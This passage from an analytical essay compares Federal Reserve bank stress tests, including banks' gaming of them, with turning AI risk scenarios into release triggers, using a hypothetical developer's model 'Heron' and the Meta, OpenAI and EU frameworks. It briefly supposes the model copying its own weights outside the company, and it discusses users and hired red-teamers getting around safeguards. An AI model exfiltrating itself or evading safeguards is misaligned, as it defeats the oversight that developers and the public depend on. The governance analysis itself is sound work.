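They also interviewed seventeen people who knew the tests well, including supervisors, bankers and consultants. All of them thought the tests had greatly improved how banks managed risk. Before the tests, a bank's chief financial officer would generally propose dividends based on last year's earnings and a forecast of the most likely outcome. Afterwards the chief risk officer joined the discussion, and the two had to consider what a severe recession would do to the bank. Many gave much of the credit to the Federal Reserve's public objections to weak capital planning. Full or conditional objections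 on those grounds fell from four in 2013 to one a year from 2014 to 2017, and to none in 2018.

People who ran the tests or advised banks on them are likely to think well of the tests, and the Federal Reserve was grading banks against its own standard. But if the interviewees are right, much of the improvement came from supervisors' published judgements about named banks, and the 2020 rules replaced those judgements with a formula and ordinary supervisory exams. Some interviewees already expected banks to backslide if supervisors stopped publishing their judgements.

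### Lending after the tests

A bank can also protect its capital by making fewer risky loans. Economists have studied this effect of stress tests more closely than any other, but they have repeatedly had difficulty isolating it because the tested banks are the largest, and large banks differ from small ones in many other ways.

Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests*, compared tested banks with untested ones before and after the tests began. Much of their data covers large loans shared by several banks and made between 2004 and 2014. They found that tested banks began to charge more, lend smaller amounts and ask for earlier repayment, and that the reduction in credit fell mostly on riskier borrowers. The comparison can't separate the effects of the tests from those of other rules that large banks faced after 2010. The effects were generally stronger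 at banks that passed, which is hard to explain if fear of failing was the cause, although some banks may have passed because they had already cut back on risky loans. However, Lambertini and Mukherjee (2021), in *Stress tests and loan pricing*, found that banks that failed the tests raised the price of their loans.

Cortés and colleagues got around part of the difficulty by comparing tested banks with each other. For each of 32 banking groups, they measured how far the test projected its capital ratio would fall, then looked at its loans of under $1 million, county by county. A bank that takes more risks might both lend faster and do worse in the test, which would hide any cut in lending. So they compared each bank's lending in risky counties, where employment swings strongly with the national economy, with its lending in safe ones.

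When a bank's projected fall was larger by one standard deviation (a typical difference between banks), its small-business lending shrank by about 2 percent more in the riskiest quarter of counties than in the safest quarter. Banks cut lending only where they had no branch. Where they had one, they kept lending but charged about 0.55 percentage points more interest, compared with 0.15 points more elsewhere. The Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?*, a later summary by one of the co-authors, measures exposure by how close the projected ratios came to the regulatory minimums. It reports the same pattern, with a lending gap of 2.5 percent and smaller interest rate effects of 0.38 points where banks had a branch and 0.14 points elsewhere.

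Small businesses in the affected counties did not end up with less credit overall, because small untested banks lent more. The tests seem to have moved some risky lending out of the largest banks. Whether that made the financial system safer depends on how well the small banks can bear the losses, which these studies do not measure.

Not every study finds even this much. *The Impact of Post-Stress Tests Capital on Bank Lending* (Bassett and Berrospide, 2018) found no sign that the extra capital implied by the official tests unduly held back lending or made banks tighten their standards. The paper measures that extra capital by comparing the Federal Reserve's model with each bank's own model of the same recession. If a bank's model leaves it with 9 percent capital and the Federal Reserve's model leaves it with 8, the official test implies one extra point. Tested banks did lend less freely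 than smaller ones, but loan demand and the banks' experience in the crisis seemed to explain the difference. A bank whose model was as strict as the Federal Reserve's would score zero on this measure even if the test had greatly changed its lending, so the result is compatible with the one from the county data.

Together, the studies suggest a modest shift away from riskier borrowers and no clear loss of credit to the economy. Kohn and Liang think the shift may be "a feature rather than a bug", since banks lent too readily before 2008. But nobody has worked out how much lending is right, and their review covered only years of growth, whereas the buffers exist for recessions.

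Kohn and Liang worked through what a moderate recession might do under the rules of the time. One of the eight largest banks starts with a capital ratio of 12.3 percent. Over a year it loses 2.2 points to bad loans and trading, 0.6 to dividends and 0.7 to buybacks, which leaves 8.8. After setting aside 0.7 points for future dividends and the 4.5 percent minimum, the bank can pass the next test only if its projected losses stay below 3.6 points. In earlier years, the average for such banks had ranged from 3.3 to 5.5. A bank that saw this coming might cut its lending in the first year of the recession, when the tests should be helping it to keep lending. The same calculation left the other tested banks plenty of room. The example rests on averages and assumed payouts, and the rules have changed since, but it shows how a binding test can make a downturn worse if the requirements stay strict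 once losses have begun.

### The case that consequences spoil the test

Some critics accept that the link strengthened banks but think it is now damaging the test itself. Barr has made the case at length, and it comes down to four steps:

1. A test with legal consequences invites legal challenge.
2. Challenge leads the tester to disclose its methods.
3. Disclosure lets banks game the test, and slows down changes to it.
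4. The test therefore reveals less about the banks.

The banks' lawsuit of December 2024 is good evidence that attaching legal consequences to test results invites challenge. Trade associations sued the Federal Reserve over its use of stress test results to set capital buffers. They argued that it should publish its models and scenarios as proposals and take public comment, as US agencies normally must before a new regulation becomes binding. Banks had also complained about secrecy before 2020, when supervisors could reject their payout plans. The formula introduced that year strengthened their legal argument because it fed the models' results directly into a binding requirement.

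Disclosure followed, but the lawsuit alone didn't make it inevitable. The Board promised to seek comment on its models and scenarios partly in anticipation of the litigation, which Barr calls "a policy choice". Another Board might have fought the case, or removed the grounds for it by changing what the test does. Disclosure is hard to reverse because, as Barr pointed out when he voted against the proposals in October 2025, the Board cannot take back a published model, and the information stays useful until the model changes substantially.

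Barr's best example of gaming is the "macro hedge", which some banks began to use in the late 2010s. Suppose a bank pays $10 million for a three-month contract that will pay it $1 billion if share prices halve. (The figures are invented.) The contract is cheap because investors think such a crash very unlikely. The stress scenario assumes a similar crash, so the contract greatly reduces the bank's projected losses. In a real recession, the contract might run out before the worst arrived, and with markets already falling, a new one could cost more than the bank could afford. Barr says such hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars until supervisors dealt with them.

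The episode shows that banks will game a test that costs them money, but it happened while the Federal Reserve was keeping the details of its models secret. The banks only needed to know that the next scenario would contain a deep recession, as it always did, with unemployment peaking at 10 percent or more. So the macro hedges don't show how much worse gaming would get once the models were public. It could plausibly get worse, because a bank that has the full model can look for loans whose risk the model understates. Barr says the Board acknowledged in its own proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

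Bassett and Berrospide note that the Federal Reserve used to release each scenario only after the date on which it measured banks' balance sheets, so that banks couldn't rearrange them for the test. For the 2026 test, the Board published a draft scenario in October 2025, more than two months before the year-end balance sheets. TNOnline reports that the final rules of September 2026 adjust the timetable, so the time between the scenario's release and the balance sheet date may change.

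Barr supports the claim that disclosure slows updating with the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee a large share of American home loans. Their regulator also ran stress tests on them before the financial crisis. Barr says the tests became formulaic and failed to capture the growing risks. The government had to take control of both companies in September 2008. He relies on a 2015 working paper by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, whose title calls the episode a failure of supervisory stress testing.

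The case is a serious warning about tests that don't change with the risks. It is weaker evidence about public comment, because Barr's brief account doesn't separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of the regulator's failure to revise its test. A yearly round of public comment will give the Federal Reserve a regular occasion to revise its models, but it may also make revision so laborious that the Fed avoids it. Barr took the 2026 freeze on buffers as proof that the process was already making the tests stagnate. A one-year freeze during a change of rules could also result from the transition itself, and the 2027 and 2028 tests will be better evidence.

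Barr also expects public comment to weaken the test over time, because banks will object to the parts that raise their requirements but not to those that understate risk. He calculated that the proposed new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Board replied that changes to its revenue model largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on estimates from the banks.

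Comments affect the outcome. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reported that Bowman had singled out two provisions of the final framework that came from comments. But the final rules don't all favour the banks, since those with large trading books face a second market shock.

The hardest step to check is whether the test ends up revealing less, because nobody can observe what a different test would have uncovered. The tests may have become somewhat less informative long before disclosure. Kohn and Liang found that a bank's projected losses in one year were a good predictor of its projected losses in the next, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.93 from 2014 to 2018, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They cite Glasserman and Tangirala, who found the loan-loss projections of the early tests almost perfectly predictable from one year to the next.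 Supervisors learn little from a test that keeps giving nearly the same result, regardless of who has seen the models.

Barr also warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk models and copy the official one. While the official models were secret, such copying was limited. In 2018, 11 of the 27 banks that published their own results straight after the official ones projected worse outcomes than the Federal Reserve did. However, a few of the people Kohn and Liang interviewed worried that banks were spending too much effort imitating the official models, and publishing the models makes imitation much easier.

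Barr also predicts that banks will hold less spare capital above their requirements once the test becomes more predictable. If banks held spare capital because of uncertainty, those with the most variable results should have held the most, but Kohn and Liang found no such relationship at the end of 2018. They had only five years of data and asked for more research, so this is only mild evidence against the prediction.

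### Separating the tests from capital

In September 2025 Barr proposed setting banks' capital buffers by regulation, with no input from the year's stress test. The Federal Reserve would continue to test banks every year and publish each bank's result. Supervisors and bank managers could still use the results to judge how much capital a bank needed.

Barr thinks the current minimum buffer of 2.5 percent would be enough for most banks without global surcharges. The largest trading banks have needed more than that, so he would add a requirement linked to the risks in their trading books. To keep Goldman Sachs at its 3.4 percent, for example, the new requirement would have to be about 0.9 percentage points. If the tests regularly showed that the fixed requirements were too low or too high, the Board could revise them through public rulemaking.

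Under the proposal, no legal requirement would rest on the models, so there would be no legal reason to publish them. Supervisors could then change the models quickly, surprise the banks and run several scenarios. Barr admits that a general formula would fit individual banks less well than their own test results do. In exceptional cases, he would have the Board order a particular bank to hold more capital, using judgement as well as the test, much as British supervisors do.

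Banks and their supporters objected that the Federal Reserve set legal requirements using models no outsider could examine, so banks couldn't check why the requirements changed from year to year. ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American Bankers Association, carried praise for the October 2025 proposals as a good day for "the rule of law". The journal also quoted a statement in which Bowman described the Board as committed to smaller yearly swings and greater transparency. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, told Banking Dive in a statement that Barr's approach was "poor policy" and inconsistent with the law and with the Board's commitments to a federal court.

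The complaint about accountability is strong as long as the tests set requirements, but much weaker against Barr's plan, under which they wouldn't. A bank would then know its requirement from a published regulation. It would lose the chance to dispute the test, even though a poor published result could still embarrass it, and it would lose any reward for a good one. The complaint about volatility depends on how much one thinks a risk measure should move. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also opposed the changes, said in Banking Dive that "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." The correlations between successive years suggest that results were fairly steady between 2014 and 2018, though a change that looks small across the industry can still upset one bank's dividend plans.

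A practical weakness of Barr's plan is that a Board that wants lower requirements could easily accept cutting the link but not raising the fixed requirements. The Board took up three capital proposals in March 2026. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) objected that, together with the changes to the stress tests, they would lower common equity. If the Board had already made the tests advisory, a bad result would not have prevented the reduction.

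The 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank gives another reason for caution. Supervisors had known about the bank's interest-rate and liquidity risks for at least nine months. The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports that Bowman said in an October 2026 speech that the bank had 54 formal supervisory findings from 2019 until it failed, none of which addressed those core risks. She argued that supervisors need "a clear path from information to judgment and from judgment to action". The findings came from ordinary supervision, not a stress test, but they illustrate what can happen to warnings that have no set consequence. Barr's plan would depend on supervisors handling their warnings better.

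### What any binding test inherits

Much of this would apply wherever a test result has adverse consequences for the tested party. That party will look for the easiest way to improve the measured quantity, which may leave the danger untouched. A useful check is whether the change that improved the score would also help in the real event. Macro hedges fail that check, but supervisors had to notice this and refuse to count them. Even a link that works by formula therefore needs somebody with the authority to reject a score as not genuine, and the tested party will want a way to contest that decision.

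Attaching consequences to a test also changes the tester's incentives. In the economic model from Shapiro and Zeng's *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, a regulator who cares about lending anticipates how banks will react, and so may run a soft test to encourage them to lend, run a tough one to deter them from taking risks, or delay the test. The model shows what could happen, not how any actual regulator behaved. It does help explain why public money mattered so much in 2009. A tester with no remedy has a reason to avoid finding a problem, but supervisors could announce a $75 billion shortfall because there was a way to fill it.

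A tester can publish the results, an outline of the method and the consequence of a bad result, while withholding the specific questions until it is too late to prepare for them. The Federal Reserve worked roughly this way for years. This approach lets outsiders see that a bad result had its stated effect, but it won't satisfy people who think the method itself is wrong, and the banks' lawsuit shows that such critics may have the law on their side.

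A tester can also run a second set of tests that have no consequences. While Barr was vice chair for supervision, the Federal Reserve tested banks against a combination of inflation and recession, and against the failure of large financial firms outside the banking system, without using the results to set capital requirements. Banks have little to gain from gaming such tests, and the tester can change them every year. The results can improve the binding test or the fixed requirement if someone is responsible for proposing the change by a set date.

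## Turning an AI scenario into a trigger

The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests measure all the losses from a hypothetical recession in dollars, whether they come from mortgage defaults, falling share prices or the failure of a large trading partner. The losses can therefore be added together without deciding how many bad mortgages equal one failed trading partner. The tests also don't require an estimate of how likely the recession is, because the Federal Reserve picks a severe one and requires banks to hold enough capital to get through it.

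The results of AI scenarios can't all be measured in one unit. Larkfield's staff might work through one scenario in which a gang shuts down hospitals, one in which terrorists learn to grow a pathogen, and one in which Heron copies its own weights to a server outside the company. These would lead to lost money, deaths, and a loss of control whose eventual harm no one can predict. Larkfield also needs some idea of the odds, on which experts disagree. It has no equivalent of bank capital to absorb an epidemic, so it can only make one less likely, and without the odds it can't tell when it has done enough.

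*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) borrows its definition of risk from safety engineering: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The bank test fixes the scenario, leaves out the likelihood and measures the consequences in dollars. An AI developer that wants a trigger has to address all three. It can set a limit on the risk itself, set a limit on what the model can do, or pair a measure of the danger with a minimum standard for the safeguards.

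### Twenty groups and a tolerance

Suppose that twenty criminal groups a year want to attack a hospital network, but each lacks some piece of technical help and will fail without it. Larkfield's analysts put the chance that Heron supplies this help to any one group at 0.3. A group with the help has a 0.05 chance of success, and a successful attack does $500 million in damage. The expected damage is

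> 20 groups × 0.3 × 0.05 × $500 million = $150 million a year

Larkfield decided beforehand to accept at most $100 million a year, so Heron can't go on open sale as it is.

Of the four figures, the 0.3 chance depends most directly on Heron. The other three multiply to $500 million, so the expected damage is $500 million times that chance.

| Chance that Heron supplies the help | Expected damage a year | Within the tolerance? | Share of the help that safeguards must block |
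|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $25 million | Yes | None |
| 0.2 | $100 million | Just | None |
| 0.3 | $150 million | No | One third |
| 0.6 | $300 million | No | Two thirds |

Larkfield's decision changes at 0.2. Two careful analysts could estimate 0.15 and 0.25, a small difference for this subject, and lead Larkfield to opposite decisions.

The yearly average also does not show how much damage would vary from year to year. With the chance at 0.3, about three years in four would pass without a successful attack, and the remaining one would bring at least $500 million in damage.

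### What a risk threshold has to settle

Larkfield's $100 million is a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that many dangerous industries use such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

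Such a limit gives AI scenarios something like the banks' common unit. Larkfield could set the same limit on expected deaths for cyberattacks and bioweapons, and would then notice if it was spending most of its safety budget on the smaller danger. But putting deaths and lost money on one scale requires putting a price on a life. Regulators disagree even when they count only deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

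The scope of the limit can matter as much as its size. If Larkfield's analysts split the twenty groups into ten that attack hospitals and ten that attack city governments, each scenario comes to $75 million. Each passes a $100 million limit, though their combined $150 million would fail it. US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, at 30 in a million each, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. Larkfield would also be better off with one limit for all its scenarios.

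The trigger must also specify which damage to attribute to Heron. If a rival's model would have given the gang the same help, Larkfield could argue that Heron adds no damage. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

They advise letting risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. A company would use its risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those. Crossing the risk threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or run extra tests. On Larkfield's scale of force, that makes the result answerable, unless the company also needs permission from its board or regulator to go ahead.

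### From threat scenarios to a test score

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* derives these thresholds from scenarios without assigning probabilities. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as a cheap cyberattack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss. Its staff, sometimes with outside experts, work out threat scenarios that could lead to that outcome. They then identify the abilities a model would need to contribute and choose tests for those abilities.

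An outcome has to meet four criteria. First, Meta must be able to trace a causal path to it and simulate part of that path. Second, the harm must be vast. Third, nobody can bring about the outcome today, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI. Fourth, the damage must be immediate or beyond repair. Larkfield's hospital scenario might fail the third criterion, since gangs already attack hospitals, unless Heron made the attacks much cheaper or more frequent.

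To test whether a model can break into computer systems, Meta starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a single target to find a hidden piece of text. The score is the chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten attempts. A model that reaches 75 percent in any category gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta won't deploy it as planned until Meta has run harder tests. The rating stands if, for example, the model then breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms. Meta will deploy a "high" model only with validated safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

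Allowing ten attempts makes the first bar lower than it looks. If the attempts were independent and the challenges equally hard, a model with a 13 percent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt would reach 75 percent. That suits a screening test, which should catch any model that might be dangerous.

This is fairly close to a binding link, because a score leads to a named consequence. But Meta gives most of its figures as examples, has no fixed set of tests, and leaves the rating to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

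Meta's rule also gives a model that can break into a company network the same rating whether two gangs or two hundred would use it. Koessler and colleagues argue that ignoring likelihood can make capability thresholds too strict, because criminals may lack access to the model or defenders may have caught up. Ignoring likelihood can also make thresholds too lax. With two hundred groups instead of twenty, a Heron that supplied the missing help only 5 percent of the time would still cause $250 million in expected damage.

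### Pairing the danger with the safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the risk threshold, which it calls a risk tolerance, and translates it into two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking benchmark, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator, such as how often users get around the safeguards, is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. Any two of the tolerance, the danger level and the safeguard level determine the third.

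Larkfield can do this by working backwards from its tolerance. If the tolerance is $100 million, the chance that a group gets the missing help must not exceed 0.2. If that chance would be 0.3 with Heron and no safeguards, the safeguards have to stop at least a third of the groups Heron would otherwise have helped. They would have to stop at least two thirds if next year's model raised the chance to 0.6.

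The stress test can check whether they do, if the forty break-in exercises, run with the safeguards on, are a fair stand-in for forty groups looking for help. The comparison is rough, since hired professionals may be better than gangs at getting past safeguards, while gangs have more than two weeks. If the true chance were 0.2, the attackers would complete three exercises or fewer only about 3 percent of the time, so a result that low is good evidence that the chance is below 0.2. Larkfield's trigger of four therefore follows from the scenario and the tolerance.

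The drawback is false alarms, because the count is noisy. A model with a true chance of 0.1, half of what the tolerance allows, would still meet the trigger more often than not, and Larkfield would restrict it needlessly.

Campos and colleagues give an example they label fictional. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must protect it to a published security grade to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage under 1 percent. For Heron, this kind of tolerance would be far stricter than the $100 million average. The yearly chance of at least one successful attack is about 26 percent when Heron supplies the help 30 percent of the time. To bring that chance down to 1 percent, the safeguards would have to limit Heron to supplying the help about 1 percent of the time. Larkfield would need some 300 exercises without a success to show that with 95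 percent confidence.

Campos and colleagues recommend that a developer pause development if it can't reach the safeguard level it needs, and resume only when it can. They say few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer mostly has to limit the model's capabilities instead. They acknowledge in a footnote that current practice makes it hard to establish links like the one between 60 percent and $500 million.

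### Are the numbers spurious?

Someone at Larkfield will object that the numbers are made up. If each of the four figures in the calculation could be half or double the analysts' estimate, the expected damage could be anywhere from about $9 million to $2.4 billion a year. It would reach those extremes only if all four errors pushed the result in the same direction, but a much smaller error is enough to change the decision. A sales director who wants the release would only have to argue that the 0.3 should be 0.2.

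Research on quantitative risk modelling gives this objection some support. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks from much the same inputs as Larkfield's sum: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one of these models, they asked nine security experts how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI model with a given benchmark score. The experts gave ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the ranges to produce a spread of total damage instead of a single figure.

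The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, which must be between 0 and 1. For Heron, the estimates of twenty groups and $500 million are therefore more doubtful than the probability of 0.3. Estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, which suggests that they are least reliable for the most capable models, where the release decision matters most.

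The researchers also used language models to simulate the experts. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the humans and predicted a lower total risk, and the gap in predicted risk widened on harder tasks. A company that automated its estimates this way might get figures that look more certain and more reassuring. Current AI systems raised the expected damage in seven of the nine modeled scenarios, but in their cyber study, Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

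Data on past harm can't settle much so far. A companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), notes how little data there is on harm directly traceable to AI systems, and does not claim to cover diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still calls risk modelling for frontier AI nascent and says the limits of expert judgement in this field are underexplored. Published practice may be weaker than the research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 9 percent for its risk modelling method and found minimal detail on how the company determines severity and probability.

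But Larkfield would still be relying on guesses if it set a capability threshold instead. Its trigger of four exercises out of forty suits a world with twenty groups, a 0.05 chance of success and $500 million in damage. With forty groups, a trigger of four would be too high. A committee that picks four because it feels about right is still assuming a number of groups, but because the assumption isn't written down, nobody can point out that the number has doubled. Benchmark scores don't provide a firmer basis for a threshold. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) found that no existing cybersecurity benchmark links particular scores to concrete threats.

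Written figures are also useful because they can turn out to be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out in their method paper that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't move, a review can easily follow. A company that predicts a "significant" rise can explain away almost any outcome. Experts who disagree can also use the figures to find out which one they disagree about.

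The objection is strongest when a company makes a fresh estimate just before a release and bases its decision on that. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes low estimates easy to defend. A count of completed exercises is much harder to understate. Larkfield would therefore do better to do the calculation early, using outsiders' estimates as well as its own, publish it with the trigger that follows from it, and then base the release decision on the stress test. If the number of gangs later changes, the company can revise the trigger through its ordinary amendment rule. This gives risk estimates more weight than Koessler and colleagues recommend, since they would let a company with good reasons keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates don't support.

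### Signposts

Some planning methods turn scenarios into triggers without requiring agreement on how likely each scenario is. Robust decision making, for example, tests several plans against many possible futures and looks for one that does acceptably in most of them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends it for AI governance, where forecasts are contested.

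Larkfield could try a small version. Suppose there might be 10, 20 or 40 groups, an attack might do $250 million, $500 million or $1 billion in damage, and the chance that Heron supplies the help might be 0.05, 0.3 or 0.6. That makes 27 possible futures, if the 0.05 chance of success stays fixed. Open sale keeps the expected damage within $100 million in 13 of them. If selling only to vetted customers cuts the chance of help to a quarter, that plan stays within the tolerance in 23. (These counts aren't probabilities, since nobody claims that the 27 futures are equally likely.)

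Vetted sale fails in four futures, each with either 40 groups or $1 billion in damage per attack. Larkfield can therefore sell to vetted customers while tracking the number of active groups and the cost of recent attacks, which planners call signposts. The company would attach a trigger to each signpost, such as tightening vetting once there are 30 active groups.

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method Dutch researchers developed for water management, also accounts for how long a response takes to prepare. Planners list possible measures, work out under what conditions each would stop being good enough, and set triggers early enough to get the next measure ready. If a sea wall is adequate until the sea has risen half a metre, and a storm barrier takes fifteen years to build, planners have to decide to build the barrier well before the sea has risen that far. Similarly, if Larkfield needs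 four months to improve its screening software, it has to begin while vetted sale is still within the tolerance.

Mengesha finds that existing frontier safety policies have clear internal triggers, such as test results, but lack signposts in the outside world. Signposts are expensive to maintain, however, and without steady investment the monitoring dwindles to occasional check-ins. A trigger that is too sensitive produces false alarms and pressure to relax the rule, while one that is too slow lets harm build up.

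Mengesha also proposes a public registry of scenarios. For each scenario, AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. Larkfield would then have a written plan for responding if Heron's weights escaped, even though its analysts can't say how likely that is.

### The European Union's sequence

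The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out an order in which developers should go from scenarios to a decision. Companies can choose to sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which has enforcement powers of its own. The Code's safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, large-scale risks that the most capable models pose. For each one, a signatory has to take these steps:

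1. Develop scenarios.
2. Model how the risk could turn into harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm.
3. Judge whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria described in advance and a safety margin.
4. Proceed with development, sale or use only if it is.
5. Otherwise withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes companies as comparing their risk estimates with the criteria, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows a looser connection. For the main risks, the criteria must consist of measurable tiers that describe what a model can do, and a company can choose to add risk estimates to the tiers. The estimate can be as coarse as "moderate". A signatory must consider it when judging whether the risk is acceptable, but the code prescribes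 no formula for doing so. Larkfield could estimate $150 million in damage, set a tier that Heron doesn't reach, and then argue that the risk is acceptable.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents the tiers as a form of pre-commitment, because companies have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. That removes some discretion at launch. Each company still writes its own tiers, but it has to justify them and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy.

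The safety margin has to allow for gains in capability after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, and the margin's size can change the trigger considerably. If Larkfield halved the tolerable chance of help from 0.2 to 0.1 as its margin and wanted about the same confidence, its trigger would drop from four completed exercises to one.

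Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must also send the AI Office a report that justifies its judgement. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and signposts fit naturally there. Larkfield could state that its case for Heron fails above a certain number of active groups, and the AI Office could then count the groups itself.

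## What AI developers' if-then commitments and the laws behind them require

The EU's code leaves each company to define its own tiers. AI developers were setting their own limits before the code existed, mostly as if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

### The tripwire and the Seoul promise

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The tripwire, his term for the ability that triggers the commitment, is giving advice good enough that an attempt to make and release a catastrophically damaging weapon would have a substantial chance of success. A developer whose model has this ability commits to offering the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and to storing it only where terrorists would be very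 unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky writes that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

In the ideal test for a tripwire, researchers would recruit capable people with no relevant training, give the model to some of them, and see how many in each group managed to produce a weapon. Nobody can run that test, but researchers could ask volunteers to grow a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, which is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play a future model in chats with the volunteers, then turn the transcripts into automated questions. When Karnofsky wrote, most testers used the cheapest method, quizzing the model on biology and chemistry.

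Quiz questions are easier than making a weapon, so a model that can't answer them is unlikely to be much use to a weapon maker. A model that answers them all may or may not be useful. Once a model passes easy tests like these, the developer has to run the expensive ones, assume the model could help a weapon maker, or make a judgement call.

Karnofsky had two aims for if-then commitments besides compromise between people with different forecasts. Companies would try out rules that governments might later adopt, and they would learn which safeguards they needed by when. Companies get the second benefit before any trigger is met. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said publicly that several of its teams had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

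In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and to set thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme, if they could not keep risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments specify this consequence, but each company chooses what quantity to measure and what triggers it. The text has no rule on waivers and only a general expectation that companies will keep their frameworks up to date.

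### OpenAI's two documents

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research) abilities. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved.

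For each area, OpenAI's staff first write a threat model, a scenario of how the ability could lead to severe harm, and derive the thresholds from it. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An area qualifies for thresholds only if it meets five criteria much like Meta's, one of which is that OpenAI can measure the ability. In 2025, despite the severity of the scenarios, the company moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics without thresholds. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting, and that bomb materials are hard to get.

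OpenAI then runs automated tests, choosing a warning score for each in advance. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to see what a skilled attacker might get out of it. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The panel weighs all the evidence, including doubts about the tests, and can ask for deeper tests. So the trigger is the panel's verdict rather than the score. A verdict can serve as a trigger, as it did in Larkfield's rule about safety cases, but Larkfield used an outside reviewer, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints this panel for one-year terms.

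If the panel rates a model High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. If it rates the model Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them. This is the clearest stopping rule in the document, but read strictly, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down a standard. The panel separately judges whether the model's actual safeguards are good enough.

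The first version had a tighter rule, which Karnofsky describes as letting OpenAI deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation, and keep developing only those that scored "high" or below. OpenAI has since stopped rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model, calling that approach flawed, and now assesses each safeguard separately. The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses a standard test question may still give harmful answers to a persistent attacker. But the change also replaced a score with a judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

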